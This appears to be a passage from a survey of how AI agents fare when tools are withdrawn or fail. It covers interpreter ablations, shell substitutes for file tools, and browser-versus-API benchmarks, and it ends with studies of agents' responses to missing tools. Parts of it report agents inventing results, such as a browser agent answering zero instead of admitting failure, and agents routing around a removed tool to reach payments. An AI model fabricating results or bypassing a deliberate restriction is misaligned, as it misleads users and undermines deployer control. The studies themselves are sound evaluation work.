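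The agent wrote more to make up for the missing interpreter. On MathVision, its answers grew from 904 tokens to 1,626. On MathVerse, another set of problems with diagrams, they grew from 573 to 917, and the agent's score fell from 52.2 to 48.6. The increase doesn't show in the overall average because the agent wrote much less on questions about photographs.

### The call without the result, and the result without the call

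Calling a code interpreter could help an agent because of the result it returns or because writing the code makes the agent reason. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues edited the agents' existing runs. In the format-only test, they kept the code but replaced its result with an empty placeholder. In the result-only test, they deleted the code and kept the result. The agent then gave a final answer from the edited text.

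On MathVerse, DeepEyesV2 scored 52.2 with the complete loop, 48.0 with only the code and 40.2 with only the results. Removing the results lowered the score by about 4 points, and removing the code lowered it by 12. For this agent, writing a program seems to be partly a way of reasoning, much as describing jigsaw pieces in a tool call was in an earlier experiment. However, the results-only score could also be low because output with no code before it looks unlike anything in the agent's training.

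The researchers also measured how often an edited run and the normal run got the same questions right or wrong. DeepEyesV2's results matched its normal run more often when it kept the code, and Thyme's matched more often when it kept the tool results. The difference for Thyme was small, at 89.6% against 88.8% on mathematics and logic. Thyme seldom called a tool, so there was usually nothing to edit.

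Tests of these two agents can't settle the question for frontier models. Both agents are small, and developers now train much larger models intensively to use an interpreter. The test questions also required little computation. With tools, DeepEyesV2 averaged 445 tokens per question and Thyme 272, so the tests could not show what happens when a calculation would take 100,000 tokens to work through in text.

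### Gains by type of task

In *TIDE-Bench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.4, on the same questions with and without tools. With tools, the systems could run code on the mathematics questions and search on the factual ones. The mathematics averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Type of question | Average change with tools, in points |
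|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short, obscure facts | +25.9 |
| HotpotQA | Facts combined from several pages | +4.1 |
| SQuAD v2 | Questions that may have no answer | −7.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −3.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | −2.4 |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | −0.6 |

On these tests, search greatly improved accuracy on isolated facts, while code execution brought no average improvement in mathematics. This was despite Li and colleagues keeping only the school problems that were hard for Qwen3-4B without tools, which should have favoured the interpreter. They suggest that code helps only if the model first turns the problem into a correct program. Running code sometimes shortened the models' answers on the harder problems, so losing it could raise costs even where it doesn't lower accuracy.

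Without tools, Search-R1, which its developers trained for search rather than code, fell by 14 points on GSM8K and accounts for more than half of the average loss there. GPT-5.4's drop on Omni-MATH, from 68.4% to 60.0%, is harder to dismiss. The stronger models already scored above 90% on GSM8K and MATH without tools, so an interpreter could not raise their scores much.

Models don't always use an interpreter when it would help. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes an older study of how models choose between code and text. GPT-3.5 chose code more often and benefited from it, while GPT-4o tended to reason in text and made more errors on moderately hard problems. Testing a model like GPT-4o with and without an interpreter would understate how much an interpreter can help, because the model often reasons in text even when it has one.

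### Research mathematics with a newer model

School and competition problems are now too easy to show much about the best models. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. Under the guidelines, a question should not have a computation at its core, though solvers could use one.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 of the questions with web search but no interpreter, and 90 with both. This gap is much larger than in the other experiments, but the interpreter doesn't account for all of it. The researchers also raised the model's reasoning effort from the second-highest setting to the highest, and they ran each version only once. Without an interpreter, the model often used up its token budget on repeated web searches, and it gave no answer to 16 questions. Solving all 16 would have raised its score to 84. Removing search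 as well, or telling the model to work the problem out in text, might have recovered some of them.

In early trials, the models of spring 2026 did worse with code execution than without it, because they resorted to brute-force computations that timed out. Stump and colleagues therefore switched off code and search for the first round, in which GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions in one attempt each. They report that the September models balance code, search and reasoning much better.

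One question in the collection asks for the number of ways to arrange 20 items so that two particular patterns never occur and exactly 30 pairs are out of order. There are about 2.4 quintillion arrangements, too many for even a program to check one by one in a reasonable time, so a solver has to find some structure in the problem first. At least one model gave the right answer in the first round by reasoning in text, without code or search.

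### The case that tools enlarge what a model can solve

Lin and Xu argue, with a formal proof, that an interpreter does more than save effort. They define a model's support as the set of all texts it could produce with nonzero probability, and its empirical support as the subset with probability of at least some threshold ε. Their first theorem is that, for some ε and some family of problems, a model's empirical support with a tool strictly contains its empirical support without the tool.

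The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new input and always repeats its answer for the same input. A model that can call the box gets the string every time. A model that cannot has to guess, so

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × 2⁻ᵐ

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of writing a correct solution *y* with the tool and *q*(*y*) the probability without it. With 128 bits, the second is smaller by a factor of about 3 × 10³⁸.

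The theorem is sound about guessing, but a random oracle, unlike a real program, has no rule that anyone could follow. MD5, for example, also returns 128 bits, but a model that knows the procedure can work them out. The proof therefore fits a private database, whose contents a model could only guess, better than it fits a Python interpreter.

The second theorem is closer to the practical problem. It assumes a token budget *B* and applies to strategies instead of particular texts. A strategy is feasible if the model can carry it out within the budget. The program for a loop stays about the same length however many times the loop runs, while a written trace grows with every step. For any budget, some problems are therefore large enough that the strategy is feasible only with an interpreter. Writing out the 10,000-step loop above would exceed the limit of 128,000 tokens that Stump and colleagues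 set for the GPT models.

This second result concerns strategies, not answers, so a model without an interpreter can still find that *x* returns to 7 even though it can't trace our loop within that budget. Both theorems also assume that a model with a tool can ignore it and do whatever it could do without it. But the proof of the first theorem shows only that text solutions keep some probability, not that they stay above the threshold ε. In practice, models can do worse with a tool, as GPT-4.1-mini did with a calculator on school mathematics.

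Lin and Xu also tested two versions of Qwen3-8B, one with Python and one using only text, on Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very hard competition problems. With one attempt, the Python version solved 51.3% of the problems and the text version 35.9%. With 256 attempts, they solved 82.0% and 68.4%. Of all the problems, 15.4% were solvable only with Python and 1.8% only in text. Even on the least computational problems, the Python version was about 9 percentage points ahead after 256 attempts.

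Some of that lead may come from training. The version with Python had been through reinforcement learning, and the paper describes its text baseline for this test only as "Qwen3 8B". Both versions also had to finish within 16,384 tokens, which would disadvantage the one that had to write out every step.

These results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues. The theorems require only that some problems be unsolvable without a tool, whereas the 93.2% reflects how often such problems appeared in 15 existing benchmarks. About 81% of the problems that Qwen3-8B could solve with Python were also solvable in text, and the corresponding figure for DeepEyesV2 on MathVision was 74.3%. These two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first allows 256 attempts and the second only one in each setting. In both studies, most of the problems solved with the interpreter could also be solved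 in text, but a sizeable share of the hard mathematics problems were solved only with it.

Lin and Xu also found that more tool use does not always help. When they trained the model to run code earlier, it went from 1.3 to 3.3 rounds of code per problem on AIME25, a set of competition problems, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

An interpreter can make up for a lack of training in long reasoning. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025), researchers gave an interpreter to four models without this training and adapted them with five training problems per task. Across eight tasks, the adapted models could beat versions of the same models that had been trained to reason. A model without reasoning training would probably lose more performance than a reasoning model if a deployer took the interpreter away.

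### Where text runs out

Without code execution, a model is most clearly limited on long exact computations that have no shortcut. For example, to find a number whose hash begins with six zeros in hexadecimal notation, a program has to try about 17 million numbers on average. If a model needed 10,000 tokens to work out one hash in text, the search would take about 170 billion tokens. Better accuracy would not make a search that long practical.

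Large data files cause trouble even when the computation is as easy as adding up a column. A model with an interpreter can write a line of code that opens the file and returns the total. If the model has no interpreter, the harness would have to paste the rows into its input. A table with a million rows, at 20 tokens a row, comes to 20 million tokens, and most of them would not fit. The model could estimate the total from a sample of rows, which may be enough for some purposes but not for a company's accounts.

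People run some programs for their effects, such as renaming 500 files, starting a web server or training a small model. Reasoning in text cannot produce these effects, just as it cannot issue a refund. It also cannot replace running software tests. A model can read a program and predict, perhaps correctly, that it will pass its tests, but developers run tests because such predictions are sometimes wrong.

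## One tool doing the work of another

A model that loses a tool can't rename 500 files by reasoning in text, but it can often do so with another tool. If a deployer removes a coding agent's file editor but leaves its command shell, the agent can edit files through the shell. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) found that two coding agents solved about as many tasks with a single tool for running code as with their full sets of tools.

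### When other tools cover a removed one

The remaining tools cover a removed tool if some sequence of permitted calls yields the same information or the same effect. The notation of Xu and colleagues makes this more exact. A call to the removed tool *t* would have been

Exec(*t*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s′*)

The remaining tools cover this call if the model, starting from the same state *s*, can make a series of calls that gives it enough feedback to work out *f* and leaves the environment in state *s′*, apart from differences that don't matter to the task. A second weather service can therefore cover a weather lookup, but only a tool that moves the money can cover a refund.

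Whether one tool can replace another depends on the task. A tool that fetches web pages can replace a search engine if the model already knows the address of the page it needs, but not if it has to find the page first. Sometimes the replacement works in only one direction. A shell can replace a file viewer because it can display files, but a file viewer can't replace a shell because it can't run programs.

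Even when the remaining tools can do what the removed one did, the model has to find the right sequence of calls and carry it out without a mistake. The sequence may take twenty calls where the removed tool took one.

### What a shell can cover

A command shell or code interpreter can do the work of many specialised tools. Yang, Yu and Desell point out that a shell can do everything that four of Claude Code's file tools do.

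| Removed tool | Replacement in a shell |
|---|---|
| Read (shows a file) | `cat` |
| Grep (searches the text of files) | `grep` |
| Glob (finds files by name) | `find` |
| Write (creates a file) | A command that redirects text into a file |

They treat a fifth tool, Edit, as an exception, because an exact replacement within a file is awkward to express as a shell command. It is still possible. Suppose an agent has to change a tax rate in a program. With Edit, it supplies the file's name, the old text and the new text. Without Edit, it can run a short script:

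```python
from pathlib import Path
p = Path("prices.py")
text = p.read_text()
assert text.count("rate = 0.20") == 1
p.write_text(text.replace("rate = 0.20", "rate = 0.25"))
```

The fourth line stops the script unless the old text occurs exactly once. The script gives the same result as Edit, so the shell can replace this call too, but the model has to write more and has more chances to make a mistake.

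A shell can also replace many API tools. A typical API tool sends a request over the internet and returns the reply, and the model can send the same request from the shell with one line of code. It needs the request's format, which it may have learned in training or may find in the documentation. It also needs a network connection and usually a credential.

The last two requirements often decide whether a withdrawal works. If the harness keeps the key to a refund service on another machine, a model that loses the refund tool can still write a correct request in the shell, but the service will refuse it. If the key is in a settings file that the shell can read, the model can still issue refunds. Without a network connection, a shell can work only with the files and programs already on its machine. Those files can be enough for some lookups, so an agent that can't search for a software library's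 documentation can often read the library's code instead.

### Three sets of tools for two coding agents

Yang, Yu and Desell tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent worked with three sets of tools:

1. The default set included a shell and specialised tools for working with files.
2. The shell set kept the shell and some read-only tools for looking through files, but had no file editor.
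3. The code-only set had a single tool, `execute_code`, which ran Python and shell commands in a session that kept its variables between calls.

The researchers wrote 93 computation tasks, in areas such as data processing and machine learning, and used a hidden program to grade the files the agent produced. They took another 100 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects, where an agent has to change the code so that it passes tests the agent hasn't seen. They deleted each project's history so that the agent couldn't look up the real fix, and added the tests only after the agent had finished. Each agent attempted every task three times with each set of tools.

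The table compares the code-only set with the cheaper of the other two, which was the shell set for the computation tasks and the default set for SWE-bench.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate, in points | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% |
| SWE-bench | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% |

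Pass rates differed by less than three points across all three sets of tools, and none of these differences is statistically significant. Of the cost changes, only the savings of 24.6% and 19.9% are significant. The 14.4% increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

Each agent also solved mostly the same tasks whichever tools it had. If we count a task as solved when the agent passed it in at least two of three runs, each agent had the same outcome with all three sets of tools on 91 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks. On the computation tasks, the outcomes agreed at least 96% of the time.

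All three sets of tools could run commands, however, so the experiment measured the loss of specialised tools and provides no evidence about losing that ability. It therefore tested Yang, Yu and Desell's claim that the model "solves the task with any reasonable interface" only for interfaces that could run code.

The restriction on Codex was also partly voluntary. Codex has no switch to turn off its patch tool, which edits files, so the researchers asked it in the prompt not to use the tool. They checked the logs from one round of SWE-bench runs and found that Codex nearly always complied. The tool changed files 344 times with the default set, 7 times with the shell set and 4 times with the code-only set. The check would have missed any edits Codex made by other means.

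Claude Code probably cost more on SWE-bench with the code-only set because it had to write each edit as a script. It produced 39.9% more output tokens, and the increase was larger on tasks that needed more editing. Unsuccessful runs also raised the cost. On the 49 tasks that Claude Code solved with each of the three sets, the cost difference fell to 4.1%, although it still produced 44.2% more output tokens.

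Codex saved money with the code-only set by combining commands. On SWE-bench, it averaged 17.1 tool calls per run, compared with 22.9 with the default set. In one task it made three separate lookups with the default tools, but put all three into one script when it had only `execute_code`. It also wrote its scripts to print less, so it had less text to read.

The code-only set also added a tool that the default set lacked, so these savings don't show that deleting tools makes an agent cheaper. The shell set is closer to a pure withdrawal, and Codex cost 4.8% more on SWE-bench with it than with the default tools.

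### From SWE-agent to a bare shell

Specialised tools made a much larger difference in 2024. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a shell and a set of commands designed for language models. The commands included a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, a search that reported at most 50 results, and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. The model solved 18.0% of 300 SWE-bench tasks with these tools and 7.3% with only an ordinary shell, a difference of 10.7 percentage points.

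That figure somewhat overstates what the commands contributed, because the first prompt included a demonstration of a solved task and the second didn't. The published results allow fairer comparisons:

| Prompt | Shell only | Shell and special commands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a demonstration | 11.0% | 18.0% | 7.0 points |
| Without a demonstration | 7.3% | 16.3% | 9.0 points |

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the editor. Removing only the edit command lowered the score from 18.0% to 10.3%, slightly below the result with no special commands. GPT-4 Turbo could still make any change through the shell, but it had trouble doing so reliably. To change one line, it might copy out the whole file and introduce an error elsewhere. It could also use `sed`, a program that replaces text, but `sed` is awkward for changes that span several lines. Neither method showed the model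 what it had changed.

Some special commands made the model perform worse than it did without them. One version of the search tool showed matches one at a time, and the model tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or room in its input. The model solved 12.0% of the tasks with this tool and 15.7% with no search tool.

The developers of SWE-agent later wrote mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model only a general-purpose shell for finding, editing and running code, according to *SWE-MILE* (2026). According to its package page, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, it scores more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 3 Pro is one of the models that reached 74% with it. The SWE-bench project now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models because it adds so little of its own.

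The rise from 18% to 74% has more than one cause. SWE-bench Verified is a different set of 500 problems, which people checked for clear descriptions and correct tests, according to SWE-bench. An agent should therefore lose fewer points to faulty tasks. The fixes for these problems are also public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. A tighter budget in 2024 probably explains little of the rise, because Yang, Jimenez and colleagues found that 93% of successful runs finished before reaching the $4 limit.

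Still, most of the rise probably comes from better models. Developers now train models heavily on coding and shell use, and a model that makes fewer mistakes with `sed` or a Python script has less need for a special editor. The 74% score alone can't establish this, because it doesn't show how the same model would do with more tools. Yang, Yu and Desell provide better evidence, since they tested the same models with and without specialised tools and found almost no difference in pass rates. A more direct test would compare a current model using SWE-agent's old commands with the same model in a bare shell.

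The result may not hold for other programming languages, because SWE-bench contains only Python projects. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with a harness with a short prompt and one shell tool. They let a model revise the prompt, tools and other parts over three rounds, and repeated the process for three models and eight languages. In Python, the revised harnesses barely helped any model solve more tasks. In most of the other languages, they helped Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but GPT-5-mini gained little in any language.

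Many of the improvements came from preventing simple omissions. The models had submitted code that didn't compile, or had failed to run the relevant test. A shell can run both the compiler and the test, but the models hadn't used it that way. A deployer who replaces specialised tools with a shell may therefore have to add instructions about steps the old tools prompted or enforced.

### Finding the distance between two parks

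A model can replace more than one tool in a single task. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SING*, describe a system that lets a model search a collection of 779 MCP servers for the tools it needs. They tested it on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 500 tasks, each with a reference solution that uses particular servers. One task asks for the straight-line distance between two national parks in Alaska, Gates of the Arctic and Glacier Bay. The reference solution uses a national parks server and a code executor. The model used neither:

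1. It searched for a tool that could "geocode", or turn a place name into coordinates, and got a list of five servers.
2. It tried a Google Maps server, which was unavailable.
3. It turned to an OpenStreetMap server and read how to call its geocoding tool.
4. It looked up the two parks and got 66.8661° N, 155.1352° W for Gates of the Arctic and 58.8142° N, 136.8721° W for Glacier Bay.
5. It calculated the distance in text, without calling a tool, and answered about 1,279 km.

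The model used the haversine formula, which gives the distance between two points on a sphere:

*d* = 2*R* arcsin √[ sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2) ]

Here *R* is the Earth's radius, φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. With a radius of 6,371 km, the expression under the root is about 0.01005 and the distance is just under 1,280 km, so the model's arithmetic was right to within a kilometre.

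The reference answer was 1,283.5 km, and the model that judged the answers accepted the difference. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of coordinates, since both parks are very large and two databases may mark them at different points. A common risk with substitute sources is that a model can do everything correctly and still get a slightly different answer, which would matter if the task required an exact match.

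Shi and colleagues chose this case to show that the reference route isn't the only one, and the case doesn't represent the average result. The model passed 40.2% of the MCP-Atlas tasks when it had to search all 779 servers, compared with 65.2% when it received the reference servers. On another benchmark, MCP-Universe, it did better by searching, where it scored 45.1% compared with 40.3%.

### APIs and browser clicks

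An agent can often do the same job on a website either by sending requests to the site's API or by clicking and typing in a browser, as a person would. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods using GPT-4o on WebArena, which has working copies of several kinds of website. One agent had only a browser, one had only the APIs and a Python interpreter to call them with, and one had all of these tools.

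We can read the results as two withdrawals from the agent that had everything. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Website | Browser and APIs | Without the browser | Without the APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (software projects) | 44.4 | 43.9 | 12.8 |
| Map | 45.9 | 45.4 | 20.2 |
| Shop | 25.7 | 25.1 | 10.2 |
| Shop administration | 41.2 | 20.3 | 22.0 |
| Copy of Reddit | 51.9 | 18.9 | 10.4 |
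| All tasks | 38.9 | 29.2 | 14.8 |

Removing the browser made almost no difference on GitLab, which has 988 API functions, but it lowered the agent's score by 33 points on the copy of Reddit, which has 31. The Reddit copy originally had only 18 functions, and the API-only agent solved 9.4% of the site's tasks until the researchers added 13 more. How much the browser helped therefore depended on how much of each site the API covered. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues more generally that APIs offer a far narrower range of actions than the pages people use.

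The last column overstates the benefit of the APIs alone, because the browser-only agent also lacked the interpreter. One task asked how many changes a particular user had made to a software project. The API-only agent fetched the list of changes and counted them in three lines of code. The browser-only agent scrolled through the page until it reached its limit of 15 steps, then answered that the user had made none. It could in principle have counted the changes with the browser, since they were on the page, but not within 15 steps.

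Another task was to delete all the negative reviews of a product. No API function could do this, and the browser-only agent needed too many steps to find the product. The agent with both tools got the product's address from the API, then opened the page in the browser and deleted the reviews.

Song and colleagues also examined 100 of the API-only agent's tasks. Half were impossible with the APIs alone. The agent solved 33 of the other 50 and failed 17 because it either misunderstood the task or made mistakes in its calls. A deployer who checked only whether the APIs covered a task would have predicted 50 successes.

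GPT-4o is now an old model, and a stronger one can do more with a browser. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five newer models in three harnesses. One was the harness from *Beyond Browsing*, with APIs that people had built. In the other two, language models had written the tools. A typical model-written tool plays back a series of clicks and keystrokes, such as the steps of a search. The table shows GPT-5's results on WebArena.

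| Additional tools | Browser only | Browser and additional tools |
|---|---|---|
| APIs built by people | 36.5% | 49.9% |
| Tools written by GPT-5-mini (WALT) | 52.9% | 50.9% |
| Tools written by GPT-4o (SkillWeaver) | 39.2% | 37.4% |

GPT-5 lost 13.4 points without the APIs, but did about 2 points better without either set of model-written tools. Those tools only operate the browser, so the browser can replace them almost by definition. The APIs gave GPT-5 more direct access to the website's data. All three kinds of tool helped GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, so withdrawing a set of recorded clicks could still hurt a cheap model that can't work out the steps reliably.

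The first column also shows how much the browser harness matters. With only a browser, GPT-5 scored 52.9% in the WALT harness, above the 49.9% it reached with APIs in the harness from *Beyond Browsing*. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the harnesses differ in several ways and the task sets differ slightly. One difference between the harnesses is that WALT gives the model screenshots, while the older one supplies only a text description of each page.

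Lou and colleagues tested the effect of screenshots separately. On the shop administration site, the APIs raised GPT-5's score by 10.9 points without screenshots and by 6.0 points with them. On the copy of Reddit, the gain fell from 18.8 points to 16.0 when screenshots were added. A deployer who withdraws an API could therefore recover part of the loss by giving the model screenshots of the page.

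### What a substitute costs

A substitute tool usually takes more steps, and each step takes time because the model has to read the result and decide what to do next. Song and colleagues found that tasks the APIs could solve needed only 2.1 API calls on average. Over all tasks, though, the API-only agent averaged 7.8 steps, most of them to read documentation, correct its own errors or check results. An agent that has just lost a familiar tool would probably need similar extra steps until it learned how the replacement worked.

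Withdrawing a tool can raise or lower the number of tokens an agent uses. A script is longer than a call to an editor, as Claude Code's results showed, but removing a tool also removes its description from the input. The harness from *Beyond Browsing* has an average of 437 API functions per website. Lou and colleagues found that adding them greatly increased the agents' token use, and also the average number of steps, because the agents spent time choosing and inspecting tools. Withdrawing those APIs would make the agents cheaper to run but less successful.

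A low cost per solved task can also be misleading. In the SWE-agent experiments, GPT-4 Turbo solved 22 tasks with a bare shell and no demonstration, and its successful runs cost an average of $0.79. With the special commands, it solved 54 tasks, and its successful runs cost an average of $1.67. The extra tasks it solved were probably harder and cost more to solve. A deployer can get a fairer figure by dividing the cost of all runs, including failures, by the number of tasks solved.

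Errors are harder to plan for because one tends to lead to others. Even with SWE-agent's editor, 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues found that an attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure. Some of that fall must reflect harder edits, which are more likely to fail in the first place. But a substitute tool that fails more often may still lead to further errors after the first.

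The most harmful errors may be those that nobody notices. SWE-agent's editor reported a syntax error immediately, while a `sed` command can change the wrong line and print nothing. The browser agent that ran out of steps gave zero as its answer instead of reporting a failure, and a user would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Tools without a substitute

Some tools are the only way to reach a particular system. If a company can send payments only through one bank's API, and the harness holds the only credential, an agent that loses the payment tool can't pay anyone. A shell can't send payments without the credential, and a different payment service can't draw on the company's account. The agent could still pay if it had a browser already logged in to the bank's website, so a deployer has to check that the API is the only way to pay.

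The same goes for a private database, since a tool for another database can't reach its data, however similar the tool looks. Shi and colleagues describe an MCP-Atlas task about posts stored in a Cassandra database. The agent reworded its search for a suitable tool more than fifteen times, but found only tools for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and for fetching web pages. None of them could reach the posts, and the agent failed the task.

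A copy of the data would change this. If the company keeps last night's backup in a folder that the agent can read, a shell may be enough to count the posts. The answer would be a few hours out of date, and any changes the agent made to the backup would not affect the live database.

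## What agents do when the tool they need is missing

In the Cassandra task, no available tool could reach the posts, so the agent's best option was to say so. Agents often do something else, such as calling a broken tool again, using one that returns the wrong data, or making up an answer. In tests published in 2026, the better models usually switched to a substitute when they had one, but many models carried on when they should have stopped.

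### Six possible responses

Suppose a customer asks whether a refund has gone through, and the agent can't use `get_refund_status`, its tool for checking refunds. The agent could respond in six ways. The right ones depend partly on whether the tool failed or the deployer deliberately removed it.

| Response | Example | If the tool failed by accident | If the deployer removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
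| Retry | Call `get_refund_status` again | Right if the fault is temporary and a repeat does no harm | Wrong, because the call will keep failing |
| Use a valid substitute | Read the refund from the payment records | Right unless the instructions require the original tool | Right only if the deployer still wants the agent to have the information |
| Use an unsuitable substitute | See that the order is marked "returned" and report a refund | Wrong | Wrong |
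| Answer from memory | Say that refunds usually take about five days | Fine as general information, if the agent says it hasn't checked | The same, unless the deployer wants no answer at all |
| Stop and say so | Tell the customer that the agent can't check refunds | Right if no valid route is left | Usually right |
| Invent a result | Report a refund on 3 March | Wrong | Wrong |

Even retrying a call can do harm. If a refund call times out, the refund may already have gone through, and a second call could pay the customer twice. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) therefore advise limiting automatic retry instructions to lookups and other calls that are safe to repeat.

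Substitution is harder to judge because the agent seldom knows why a tool is unavailable. A deployer might welcome a free substitute if they removed the tool to save money, but not if they removed it to keep the agent away from payment records. Deliberate removal may produce the same error message as an accident. For example, "403 Forbidden" could mean that a token expired overnight or that an administrator revoked it. If the deployer deleted the tool's description, the agent gets no error unless it tries to call the tool anyway.

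An agent that doesn't know why a tool is missing could consider how much harm a wrong guess would do. Reading a public web page through a second tool usually does little harm. The agent should ask before finding another way to cancel a booking or move money.

### Switching after an error

In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 300 cases in which an important tool had just returned an error and a second tool could do the same job. The model had to choose its next action, and the researchers counted how often it switched to the designated substitute, used some other tool, retried or refused.

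A separate test removed a tool that the task needed and left no substitute, so the model should have refused. The last column of the table shows how often it refused.

| Model | Switched to the substitute | Used another tool | Retried | Refused when no substitute existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0% | 18.3% | 0.7% | 65% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 77.7% | 16.7% | 4.3% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7% | 14.7% | 4.3% | 16% |
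| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 17.3% | 5.7% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 28.3% | 24.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 46.3% | 6.3% | 30% |

The top four models in the table switched tools at nearly the same rate but differed greatly in how often they refused impossible tasks. Qwen3VL-235B almost always produced a plan for a task it couldn't do. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually recognised an impossible task, but it often kept calling a broken tool when a working one was available.

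GPT-5 did well on both tests, so a model can have both skills. But the tests aren't perfectly matched. The first showed the model an error and had it choose one action, while the second showed no error and required a whole plan in advance, which was harder for all 12 models even with the right tools.

Both tests also measured only what the model planned to do, so a model that chose the substitute might still have used it badly. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

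### Failures during a whole task

Testing recovery over a whole task is difficult when tools fail at random. An agent that retries everything looks robust if the faults happen to clear, and one that sensibly switches can still fail if the second tool breaks too. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, deal with this by fixing in advance what each task allows:

1. The original route still works, so the agent can recover by retrying.
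2. One route stays blocked for the whole task, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool.
3. Every route stays blocked, and the agent should stop and pass the problem to a person.

Tools outside the blocked routes also fail at random. Each call has a 40% chance of failing, with at most five failures per task. Six of the nine kinds of failure, such as timeouts and login errors, prevent the call from running and return an explicit error. In the other three, the call runs normally but the agent receives incomplete, outdated or false data.

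The researchers tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, mostly in customer service. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, and the one improvement was within the range of chance. The largest set shows how little a score with working tools reveals about a model's ability to cope without them:

| Model | Tasks completed with working tools | Tasks completed with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9% | 25.2% |
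| GLM-4.7 | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% | 58.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 71.0% | 61.3% |

All four models scored within two points of each other when the tools worked. With tool failures, Qwen3-4B's score fell by 46.7 points and MiniMax M2.5's by 9.7.

In a further test, Qwen3-4B completed 53.2% of tasks when 5% of tool calls failed and 21.6% when 40% failed. A 40% failure rate is far higher than most deployers would tolerate.

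Chen and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B notes on how to recover. The notes included a list of which tools could replace which, rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates of how often each kind of failure had been recoverable. On 402 new tasks, the notes raised the share completed under failures from 20.1% to 36.9% without retraining. Most of the benefit came from the list and the rules, not the estimates, so a deployer could get much of it by writing down acceptable substitutes in advance.

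### A longer way round

Agents have more trouble when the substitute is a chain of several tools. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 327 shopping-related tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can't see all the tools at once, so it has to search for the ones it needs and then combine at least five calls to get an answer. It can't answer from memory, because the required values can't be guessed from general knowledge and the environment accepts an answer only if it came from a valid tool call.

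The researchers then blocked tools on some of the routes to the answer. When the agent searched for a blocked tool, it found one of three kinds of replacement. For `get_refund_status`, these would be:

- a tool that returns an explicit error, such as "endpoint unavailable"
- a tool that appears to work but returns nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna"
- a tool with a related but different purpose, such as `get_order_status`

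With nothing blocked, GPT-5.4 answered 51.90% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest. Every task still had a solution, so the drop measures how much the agent struggled to find and follow another route.

Four models were tested with each kind of replacement, and nonsense values did the most harm to all four. The models were more likely to pass bad values on to later calls when the failure was silent.

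Qwen3-4B seemed to show the opposite pattern in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. It completed 6% to 15% of tasks affected by explicit service or login errors and 21% to 34% of those affected by silent corruption. The results probably differ from PlanBench-XL's because the silently corrupted calls had still run, so a refund would have gone through even if the agent received a garbled receipt. In PlanBench-XL, the blocked tool never supplied the real value.

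In failed runs with blocked tools, agents had already found a useful tool before 71.1% of their unhelpful calls. More searching would not have helped much in those cases, because the agent needed to go back to a tool it had already found.

Encouraging agents to keep trying also had little effect. Whenever an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to continue, up to five times per task. Most models improved by less than 5 percentage points. This was a generous test, since a real user often wouldn't know the answer was wrong.

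### Where the error appears

When a call fails, a harness normally returns the error as the tool's result. Woo and colleagues tested whether agents would respond better if the same error appeared elsewhere in the conversation. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of error, each with a different correct response:

- After a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, the model should repeat the call.
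- After a fixable error, such as an empty field, it should correct the call.
- After a permanent error, such as a denial of permission, it should stop and tell the user.

In the first study, six models each went through 720 short conversations. When the error appeared in its usual place, five of them repeated a call after a temporary failure at most 37% of the time, and one never did. The researchers then removed the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note attached to the user's message. The same five models then retried or corrected their calls almost every time.

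Some models stopped much less often after that change. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors when the harness left the error unchanged. It stopped only 2% of the time when the researchers replaced the failed call with a note that retrying wouldn't help and that the model should tell the user. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time.

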